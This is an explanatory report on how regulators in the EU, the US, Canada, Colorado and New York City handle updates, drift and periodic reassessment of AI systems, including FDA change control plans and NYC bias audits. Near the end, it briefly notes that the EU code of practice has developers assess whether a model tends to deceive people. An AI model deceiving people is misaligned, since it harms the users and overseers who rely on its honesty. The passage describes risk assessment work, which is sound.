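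#### Tests on real users

Developers often test an update by giving some users the new version and comparing its results with the old version's. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. If the hiring tool's vendor used an updated version for 5% of real applicants, an authority could regard this as deploying a modified system, which might already require a new conformity assessment. Article 60 allows real-world testing of high-risk systems but requires a test plan, registration and participants' informed consent. These requirements protect applicants but would slow down a vendor that tests updates every week.

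### The missing guidelines and CERRE's proposals

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to develop guidelines on substantial modification. In January, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced work on practical guidance during the year, and Schnurr reported in June that the AI Office was preparing guidelines that would cover substantial modification. No draft of these guidelines appears to have come out by early December, so there are no official criteria yet beyond the Act and its recitals. The May draft covers only classification and refers to separate guidelines on Article 25 that the Commission is still preparing.

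Schnurr proposes that the guidelines combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications. The criteria would cover new functions that create or increase risks, and changes that "significantly" affect performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. The guidelines would also sort changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, safeguards such as output filters, or the organisation (for example, a change in who oversees the system). Routine updates would not normally count as substantial modifications.

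He suggests borrowing the method from EU guidance on medical device software, which uses worked examples and a flowchart, and from draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The test in the draft guidance is whether an update makes new attacks possible or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. This test would need adapting for AI, because an update can make a hiring tool less fair without making it less secure.

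Schnurr mainly argues that developers update software constantly and that a broad definition would discourage them from improving it. The paper's cases are hypothetical, so they do not show how many updates a broad definition would cover. CERRE's members include regulators and universities as well as companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the paper's series. Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the paper's content, but companies like these would benefit from a narrower definition.

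Recital 128 and AESIA's guideline support the stricter view, under which a change that "may affect" compliance counts as substantial. The argument for this lower threshold is that a provider often cannot know whether an update has a significant effect until it has tested the new version. The lower threshold also makes it harder for a provider that assesses its own systems to dismiss an inconvenient change as minor. Its weakness is that almost any software update "may" affect something. A workable compromise would be to require a short documented test after every update and a new conformity assessment only if the test finds a relevant effect.

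Schnurr recognises that a lenient rule could let many small changes add up, and suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on their combined effect. Suppose the lender's model judges 85% of self-employed applicants correctly at its first assessment, the minimum is 80%, and a drop of three percentage points counts as significant. Six updates that each reduce accuracy by one point would bring it down to 79%, although no single update was significant. Comparing each new version with the one first assessed would reveal a significant drop after the third update, at 82%. The definition supports this comparison because it measures changes against the initial conformity assessment.

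## Pre-approved changes to AI medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the version of a medical device that it reviewed. If the manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally needs to file a new submission and wait for the FDA to agree before selling the changed device. This is awkward for an AI model that could improve every few months with new patient data. US law therefore allows a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The EU AI Act has a similar but less detailed exemption.

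By June 2026, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most took the 510(k) pathway for moderate-risk devices, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. New types of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo pathway, while high-risk devices need premarket approval based on clinical evidence. The threshold for requiring a new submission after a change is lower for high-risk devices, because any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally requires one, even if the effect is not significant.

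### Which software changes need a new submission

The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) covers devices on the 510(k) pathway. It acknowledges that the agency and manufacturers sometimes disagree about what "significant" means, and offers four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, a record is usually enough.
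2. Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? If so, a record is usually enough.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or require a new or changed safeguard against such harm? If so, the manufacturer probably needs a new submission.
4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly connected to the intended use? If so, the manufacturer probably needs a new submission.

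If none of these answers requires a new submission, the manufacturer records its reasoning and makes the change. The manufacturer decides for itself whether a submission is needed, although FDA investigators can ask to see the records.

Suppose a device reads wrist X-rays and flags possible fractures. The manufacturer only has to document a fix for a security vulnerability or for a bug that made the device skip every tenth image. It would probably need a new submission to retrain the model to find many more fractures, even though patients would benefit, because the FDA considers positive effects as well as negative ones. The intention to significantly improve safety or effectiveness is enough on its own to require a submission.

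If a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer needs a new submission even if the new version passes every test. A manufacturer that has decided only to document a change must reconsider if routine testing produces unexpected results.

The manufacturer also has to compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, not with the previous update. This catches small changes that add up. Schnurr suggested periodic checks to address the same problem in the EU.

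### What a change plan contains

The FDA proposed change plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The agency published its guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. The current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations* (2025), came out in August 2025 and has the same three parts. It also includes a flowchart and example scenarios, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

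#### The description of modifications

The first part lists each planned change and the reason for it. The manufacturer explains how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends a "limited number" of changes without giving a maximum, as FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) also notes. Each change has to be specific enough to test, so "improve the model" is too vague.

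Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind and making the device work with another brand of scanner. A plan can also cover improving performance for a group of patients within the authorised population if the manufacturer initially lacked enough data on that group.

#### The modification protocol

The second part explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

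- **Data:** The manufacturer describes how it will collect new images, who will decide the correct answers, and how it will keep test images away from the developers. The data should represent the patients and settings for which the device is meant.
- **Retraining:** The manufacturer specifies which parts of the model can change and what starts retraining. This can be a date, a certain amount of new data or signs of drift.
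- **Performance tests:** The manufacturer sets the metrics, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If a version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the version.
- **Update procedure:** The manufacturer explains how it will install the update, inform users and change the labelling. It also describes its monitoring after release. The FDA suggests considering when to return devices to an earlier version.

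#### The impact assessment

The third part weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the planned tests control those risks. It must also cover the combined effect of all the changes. For example, a retrained fracture model might work well on images from the old scanner, and the original model might work well on images from a new scanner, but neither result shows how well the retrained model works on the new scanner's images.

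### What a plan cannot cover

By law, a planned change must keep the device within its intended use. A device on the 510(k) pathway must also remain substantially equivalent to the older device on which its clearance was based. The FDA goes further and generally excludes changes to the indications for use, which include the conditions and patients the device is for, because it would struggle to judge their safety in advance. It may allow limited exceptions, such as specifying that the device can work with an additional component.

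The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change that the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions for doctors | Adding two smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | Using a heat-sensing camera, or releasing a version for patients |
| Intensive care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Reducing false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
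| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Finding more misplaced tubes and supporting more X-ray machines | Also detecting collapsed lungs |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a particular group of patients, using the planned tests | The same retraining, but with a different method of deciding the correct answers |

In the intensive care monitor example, the manufacturer retrained the model as planned and discovered that it could also give early warnings. Doctors might value these warnings, but the plan did not cover them because it had no tests for predicting future events. The ventilator example shows that even a listed change needs a new submission if the manufacturer departs from the protocol.

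Although the guidance is not binding, an authorised plan has legal force. Releasing a device that deviates from it would generally break the law, and the FDA could seize the product or seek an injunction. The manufacturer does not have to make the changes it planned, but it will generally need a new submission to alter the plan.

Because manufacturers test their own updates, the FDA also considers whether they follow the quality rules. It must refuse a plan for a high-risk device if the manufacturer's production methods break those rules. It can refuse a plan for a 510(k) device if the violation is likely to create a serious risk to health.

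### Two updates under one plan

Suppose the plan for the fracture device allows yearly retraining on X-rays from new hospitals. (The figures here are invented.) The manufacturer tests each version on 2,000 separate X-rays, 1,400 from patients under 65 and 600 from older patients. Accuracy must be at least 90% overall and at least 87% in each age group.

| Version | Under 65 | 65 or over | Overall | Result |
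|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original device | 92% | 88% | 90.8% | Authorised |
| First update | 93% | 89% | 91.8% | Pass |
| Second update | 96% | 85% | 92.7% | Fail |

The second update's overall accuracy is 0.7 × 96% + 0.3 × 85% = 92.7%, the highest of the three. The update fails because its accuracy for older patients is 85%, below the 87% minimum. One possible cause is that the new hospitals treat many sports injuries, so most of the new images come from younger patients.

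Compared with the original device, the second update makes 56 fewer errors among younger patients and 18 more among older ones. The plan does not allow the manufacturer to trade one group's safety for another's, even if patients as a whole might benefit. The manufacturer has to record the failure and keep the first update in use. Lowering the minimum for older patients to 84% would change the plan, so the manufacturer would need the FDA's authorisation first. It could repeat the test only if it found a cause for the failure that was unrelated to the plan, such as corrupted test files.

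The first update passed, but its true accuracy for older patients could be below the minimum. With only 600 X-rays from these patients, the 95% confidence interval around the measured 89% runs from about 86.5% to 91.5%. If the plan required the whole interval to be above 87%, the first update would fail too. The manufacturer would need about 950 X-rays from older patients to pass with the same 89%. The FDA therefore asks for the sample size and statistical tests as well as the pass mark.

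Reusing the same test images can also make a new version look more accurate than it is. If the manufacturer tried ten versions on the same 2,000 X-rays and released the one that scored highest, part of that version's apparent advantage would be luck. The FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data to explain how they will prevent this.

One plan for pre-approved changes covered an update to Fibresolve, a tool that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a form of lung scarring with no known cause. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated device had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. Before release, they also had to confirm that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one in any patient subgroup they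 assessed.

### The draft guidance on the whole lifecycle

A change plan is optional, and a manufacturer that never intends to update its model has no use for one, but its device can still lose accuracy through drift. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, addresses AI devices more broadly. *From Bench to Bedside*, which reviews AI rules in health care, explains that the guidance covers quality systems, risk assessment, data management and performance validation. The guidance also discusses monitoring plans that would help manufacturers detect data drift and respond to safety problems.

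The FDA labelled the draft "Not for Implementation", and it was still a draft in May 2026, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026). The final version is on the B-list of the FDA's guidance agenda, which has lower priority than the A-list. Even a final version would contain recommendations, not requirements.

Manufacturers have binding duties after release, including reporting adverse events and maintaining a quality system. Since February 2026, the quality rules have followed the international standard ISO 13485. The FDA considers the standard's requirements "substantially similar" to the old ones, according to a note in its *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017). These duties apply to devices in general, and none sets a schedule for retesting a model.

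### How many devices have plans

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share of devices with predetermined change control plans for 2024 alone, at 28 of 168 (16.7%). The two counts are hard to reconcile. If both were right, only 15 plans would remain for 2023 and 2025 together, but *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint covering data up to April 2026, found that the FDA cleared 22 radiology devices with such plans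 in 2025 alone.

Poor records may explain part of the difference. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices in the preprint, the FDA's database did not match the device's public summary, and the researchers had to resolve the mismatch by hand. By either count, though, more than four in five new AI devices had no plan.

The radiology plans mostly covered retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment and improvements to the algorithm. The FDA's guidance encourages these changes, so the plans seem to serve their purpose where manufacturers use them.

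It is less clear why so few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and attribute it to barriers that nobody has yet identified. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had got plans authorised, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. One possible barrier is that manufacturers have to know their future changes at submission. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on proposals to introduce a similar mechanism into EU device law, argues that developers of innovative AI often can't do this. A small company might also prefer to get its first version on the market quickly and deal with updates later.

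### Recalls and loss of accuracy

The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls took place within a year of authorisation.

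The early recalls suggest that many faults were present at launch and that better testing might have caught them. They are weak evidence about drift, because a recall happens only after somebody notices a problem. If the fracture device's sensitivity fell from 92% to 88%, a doctor who sees ten fractures a month would encounter only about one extra missed fracture every two and a half months.

The FDA's reporting system would probably miss such a decline as well. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper proposing a monitoring system for medical AI, points out that gradual degradation is not a reportable event, so the agency's adverse event database cannot capture it. None of these studies measured how often authorised devices lose accuracy after release. The low number of recalls is therefore weak evidence that the devices remain accurate.

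Many hospitals lack a baseline for detecting the decline themselves. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public summaries of 691 devices cleared by the FDA up to 2023. Fewer than half of the summaries gave the size of the test sample, and only 4.5% described the patients' demographics. If the fracture device was 86% accurate at a hospital with many older patients, the hospital could not tell from a summary without demographics whether the model had deteriorated or had always been worse for that age group.

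### The dispute over transparency and monitoring

The FDA's guidance recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will learn about updates. In *Evaluating Transparency*, the radiology summaries averaged 5 out of 8 for completeness, and some scored zero. None described continuous performance monitoring or a set level of drift that would trigger retraining. Manufacturers can leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the summaries, so the full plans may contain the missing details, but hospitals and patients have no way to check.

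According to the preprint, the FDA should authorise a plan only if the manufacturer publishes its monitoring measures and thresholds in a standard format. This would help hospitals more than the current summaries do. A manufacturer might object that competitors would learn about its methods, but this better justifies withholding details of the model than withholding a threshold such as a minimum accuracy of 87%.

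Stakeholders also disagree about whether the FDA has enough power to require better monitoring. According to the Congressional Research Service, some want the agency to have new powers, while others maintain that the existing rules are flexible enough. In 2024, the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the FDA identify any new powers it needed to oversee AI devices. Congress later ordered the FDA to report on whether its powers to oversee these devices after deployment need to change. In September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the devices' performance in real use.

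Some in the second group point out that the FDA can exempt types of moderate-risk devices from 510(k) review. However, the agency recently refused a petition to exempt devices that help radiologists detect disease. *Evaluating Transparency* takes this as a sign that the FDA prefers to manage later changes through plans.

*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025), a paper for the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, argues against monitoring every AI device more closely. Coleman would reserve extra surveillance for devices whose output is unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm, and rely on the general safety rules for the rest. This would save effort on low-risk tools, but its effect on safety depends heavily on which devices count as unpredictable. A model that never changes always gives the same answer for the same X-ray, but drift can still make it less accurate. If such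 models counted as predictable, the extra surveillance would miss their gradual decline, which the general rules already fail to detect.

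## Rules with fixed review dates in Canada, the US government, Colorado and New York City

The FDA sets no schedule for retesting AI devices after release. Other authorities set review dates in their rules or name events that require a new review. Canada's federal government does this for its own departments through the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, does it for US agencies through memoranda. Colorado passed a law for companies that use AI in important decisions about people, and New York City has one for employers that use automated hiring tools.

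| Rule | Calendar trigger | Event trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A schedule that the department chooses | A change in functionality or scope | In force |
| OMB memorandum M-24-10 | At least once a year | A significant change to the AI or its conditions of use | Replaced in April 2025 |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | A schedule that the agency chooses | None named, though monitoring must detect changes | In force |
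| Colorado's SB 24-205 | At least once a year | Within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification | Repealed before it took effect |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An audit no more than a year old | None | In force |

### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Canadian directive covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This can include a system that only gives a score or a summary to the official who makes the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt.

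Departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives maximum scores of 169 points for risk and 75 for mitigation. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which is 60, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

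| Impact level | Score | Outside expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | 0–25% | None | Can be automated | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | Can be automated | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | Made by a human | Head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | Made by a human | Treasury Board |

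The last three columns are based on the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025, but expert review and human involvement still increase with the impact level.

Suppose a department's answers about a planned system for assessing disability benefit claims add up to 90 risk points. With 59 mitigation points, the system's score is 90 / 169 = 53%, which is Level III. With 60, the score falls to 76.5 / 169 = 45%, which is Level II. Under the 2023 text, that one-point difference would determine whether a human had to make the final decision on each claim.

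The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, but for questions about risk, not knowing the answer lowers the score. If the department couldn't yet answer questions worth 10 of its 90 risk points, its score would be 80 / 169 = 47%, and the project would start in Level II even without the deduction.

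Departments complete the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, so that they can correct any answers that do not describe the system they built. They must publish the final results on the government's open data portal.

The 2023 directive requires departments to review, approve and update the assessment "on a scheduled basis" after launch, including when the system's functionality or scope changes. The 2021 version required updates only after such changes. The 2023 version sets no maximum interval between reviews, and the guidance only suggests more frequent reviews for systems that are in Level III or IV, affect many people, or operate in a quickly changing environment.

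Canada is more specific about events. The scope guide gives examples of modifications that bring an older system under the directive, and requires a new assessment when a system already covered undergoes a significant modification:

| Significant modification | Not a significant modification |
|---|---|
| Upgrading the system's analytical capabilities or functioning | Regular maintenance and security patches |
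| Changing the population of clients it affects | Retraining that does not significantly affect its capabilities or functioning |
| Using it for a related or different service | Moving it unchanged to another host, such as a cloud service |

These examples settle some questions that the EU AI Act leaves open. If the department starts using its disability system for veterans' pensions, it needs a new assessment even if it doesn't change the code. But the guide relies on the word "significantly" for retraining, and it doesn't specify whether the population counts as changed when different people start applying without any decision by the department.

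The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of amendments proposed in November 2024, would have had departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrode the system, then use these records to find and correct problems. Such records could reveal a fault in the disability system long before its next scheduled review.

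The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* reports that systems developed or procured before 24 June 2025 had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the directive. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting the NIST framework to Canada, gives the same deadline.

### From yearly reviews to agency schedules in the United States

In March 2024, the Biden administration issued an OMB memorandum called *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, usually known by its number, M-24-10. For AI that affected people's rights or safety, it required federal agencies to review the risks of each use at least once a year, and after any significant modification to the AI or to the conditions or context in which they used it. Each review had to include new tests in real-world conditions, and an internal authority not directly involved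 in developing or operating the system had to oversee the review.

The Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in April 2025. The new memorandum has a single category, "high-impact AI", instead of the earlier multi-tiered system (ML Strategies, 2025). AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people, for example in health care, housing, credit or employment. A veterans' hospital that used the sepsis model to decide whom to treat would probably be using high-impact AI.

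For high-impact AI, M-25-21 requires agencies to:

- test the system before deployment
- complete an impact assessment before deployment
- monitor performance and adverse impacts
- train the people who operate the system
- provide human oversight and ways to intervene
- offer remedies or appeals to people affected by its decisions
- consult users and the public and take their feedback into account.

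Agencies had one year, until early April 2026, to document that they had put these practices in place. If a system doesn't perform well enough, the agency must have a plan to stop using it until it complies. If the agency cannot adequately reduce the risks, it must stop using the system altogether. This is stricter than the NIST framework, which only recommends stopping.

The new memorandum, M-25-21, is less strict about review dates. It requires the impact assessment to include a schedule and procedures for reassessment but doesn't set a maximum interval. Monitoring must include periodic human review and be able to detect changes in the system, its data or its context of use, but the memorandum doesn't name an event after which the agency must repeat the full assessment.

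Suppose the veterans' hospital completes its assessment in January and a pandemic doubles the model's alert rate in April. Under M-24-10, the hospital would clearly have had to review and retest the model, because the conditions of use had changed significantly. Even if nobody had noticed the change, a review would have been due by the following January. Under M-25-21, monitoring should detect the surge, but if it doesn't, the next reassessment could be two or three years away, depending on the hospital's schedule.

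An agency with hundreds of AI uses can spend more time on those that change quickly if it sets its own review schedule, while a yearly deadline can turn reviews into a formality. But the agency also has to do the reviews, which gives it a reason to postpone them. A maximum interval would limit the delay and still let the agency review riskier systems more often.

### Colorado's repealed annual assessment

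Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, would have set similar deadlines for private companies. It covered "high-risk" AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. Companies using such AI would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex or age.

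A deployer would have had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and within 90 days after an intentional and substantial modification became available. The assessment would have had to cover the system's purpose, data, performance metrics, known limitations, discrimination risks, and monitoring after deployment. After such a modification, the deployer would also have had to state how far it had used the system as the developer intended. The law exempted some companies with fewer than 50 full-time employees.

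The Colorado law defined an intentional and substantial modification as a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. This was narrower than the EU AI Act's definition of a substantial modification. An update to the lender's credit model that newly disadvantaged older applicants would have counted, even if it improved overall accuracy, but one that made the model equally less accurate for everyone probably would not have.

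The law also made an exception for planned learning, which closely resembled the EU's exception for predetermined changes. A change did not count as an intentional and substantial modification if it met four conditions:

1. The system continued to learn after release or deployment.
2. The change resulted from that learning.
3. The deployer, or a contractor working for it, had predetermined the change in the initial impact assessment.
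4. The system's technical documentation included the change.

The lender could have used this exception for a credit model that automatically learned from new repayment data every month, if it had planned these updates from the start. A new model from a different supplier would not have qualified. The yearly assessment would still have covered the learning model, including its planned changes and any drift.

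The 90-day deadline allowed deployers to assess a change after putting it into use. If the lender had released a modified model on 1 September, it could have waited until 30 November to complete the assessment. At 1,000 applications a month, it would have used the model on about 3,000 applications before having to document the new risks. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 instead recommends assessing a planned change before implementing it.

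None of these deadlines applied. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. Companies had criticised the law, and it faced a federal legal challenge. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the law.

Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies have no duties under either version in December 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* lists the remaining requirements as notice, disclosure, recordkeeping and human review or reconsideration of decisions. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

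Enforcement may begin later than January. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the original law in court, and a stay on enforcement also covers the law that replaced it. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that the stay lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI will file that request within 28 days of the state finalising its rules. The attorney general must adopt disclosure rules by 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

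The new approach relies more on the people affected. An applicant the lender wrongly rejects may learn that an automated tool influenced the decision and ask a person to reconsider it. This could correct individual errors sooner than a yearly assessment. But one applicant can't see that the model rejects older people more often than younger people with similar finances. Finding such a pattern requires comparing many decisions, which the annual assessment would have given companies a reason to do.

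### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 has the simplest date rule of the four. Employers and employment agencies may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice before using the tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*.

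The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. For a tool that selects candidates, the main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 200 of 400 men (50%) and 126 of 300 women (42%), the impact ratio for women is 42 / 50 = 0.84. US employment regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough warning level, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. If the ratio fell to 0.70 the next year, the employer would have to publish it, but this law would still allow the employer to use the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

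The law doesn't require a new audit after events such as a model change, so an audit can become outdated within weeks. If an employer completes its audit on 10 January and the vendor replaces the model in February, the employer could argue that the audit remains valid until the following January. A city inspector might reply that the new model is a different, unaudited tool, but the law doesn't define when a change turns one tool into another.

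New York City's final rules also allow an employer to rely on an audit that combines data from several employers, if that employer contributed its own data or has not used the tool before. A tool that disadvantages women at one warehouse could therefore look fair in an average across 50 companies. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, by contrast, describes the law as making employers account for how their systems treat "the actual population of job seekers".

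#### The 2024 study of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined how employers responded in the law's first year of enforcement. In the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required information, as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices about automated tools from 13 (3.3%). These figures do not show how many employers publish audits in 2026.

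Even at the time, they did not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might not have used an automated tool, or might have ignored the law. It might also have used a tool but decided that the law didn't cover it, because the city's rules apply only if the tool's output replaces human judgement or carries great weight in the decision. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance" because an outsider could not tell which explanation was true.

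Almost all the audits the researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. This could mean that most hiring tools treated the tested groups fairly similarly, but the published audits were probably not a representative sample. Employers with poor results had a reason to stop using the tool, decide that the law didn't apply or keep the audit private.

#### The state's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state auditors identified 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

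The difference between 1 and 17 shows that the department's low count was poor evidence that employers were complying. However, the 17 cases were potential violations, and one company could account for several, so they do not prove that more than half of the companies broke the law.

The auditors also criticised how the department handled complaints. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. This is a serious weakness in a law that depends on disclosure, because candidates who don't know that a tool screened them have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

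### How fully governments publish and update their assessments

Canada's published assessments offer a way to check whether departments follow the directive. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that the portal held only one assessment, from the Treasury Board. In *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Kaye (2024) found that there were 22 by August 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect. Nearly half came from the immigration department.

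The assessments also varied in quality. Treasury Board officials told Kaye that IT departments had often completed the early ones and could lack expertise in law or human rights. The assessments improved when departments involved a wider range of specialists. For William Tao, an immigration lawyer, the assessments are the main public source of information on the systems that affect his clients. One unusually detailed publication helped him and other lawyers learn that travel history and country of origin influenced how a system sorted applicants.

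It is hard to say how many assessments are missing. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses the federal AI register that Canada released in November 2025, which lists 409 systems from 42 organisations. About 160 of these systems (39%) are in production. Comparing that number with the 22 assessments would be misleading, because the two counts are more than a year apart and many registered systems, such as tools for summarising documents, may not support administrative decisions.

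The register could resolve this by linking each system to its assessment or giving the reason it doesn't need one. Das and colleagues describe fields for a system's purpose, developer, data sources and status, but not for its impact level or the date of its last review. They conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". A claimant might learn that the disability system exists but not whether its assessment is overdue.

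US agencies publish even less about individual assessments. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains that agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. They must also report and explain risk determinations and any waivers from the minimum practices. They do not have to publish the full impact assessments, so an agency can publish its inventory on time even if the underlying assessments are several years old.

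Earlier inventories were often unreliable. In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current or planned AI uses, but only five of the 20 had provided complete information on each use. Agencies can therefore publish a required yearly inventory on schedule even when its information is inaccurate. The report predates both memoranda, so it doesn't measure how well agencies comply with M-25-21.

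There is little evidence on whether organisations meet fixed review dates, because rule-makers have often moved or removed the dates before they arrived. M-24-10's minimum practices took effect on 1 December 2024, and agencies could request extensions of up to a year. OMB replaced the memorandum four months after the practices took effect, before the first yearly reviews of existing systems would normally have been due. Colorado repealed its annual assessment requirement before it took effect. Of the yearly deadlines in these four cases, only New York City's has run for more than one full cycle.

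New York City's experience suggests that a deadline does little unless outsiders can tell who has to meet it. An inspector can see that a published audit is 14 months old, but can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation if the employer can decide that its tool is outside the law. In Canada, published assessments show which systems a department considers covered, but each department sets its own review schedule, so outsiders can't tell whether a three-year-old assessment is late. A public list of covered systems, with the dates of their last and next reviews, would make missed deadlines visible in both places.

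## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models and sign the EU code of practice agree to update their main risk report at least every six months, with some exceptions. They also agree to reassess a model before releasing changes that could make it unsafe.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but it shows developers one way to meet binding duties in the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, which makes the Code weaker than a harmonised standard.

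### Models without a single purpose

Under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, a risk assessment starts from the intended purpose. This works for the lender's credit model, because the lender knows the model will score loan applicants. A general-purpose model can answer a bank's customers, rank CVs and search software for security flaws, and its developer cannot list every use in advance.

Under the code, developers assess a model's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do, such as deceive people) and its affordances (the tools, computing power and access it has). The chapter covers models rather than systems, but developers should consider the software that others may foreseeably build around the model.

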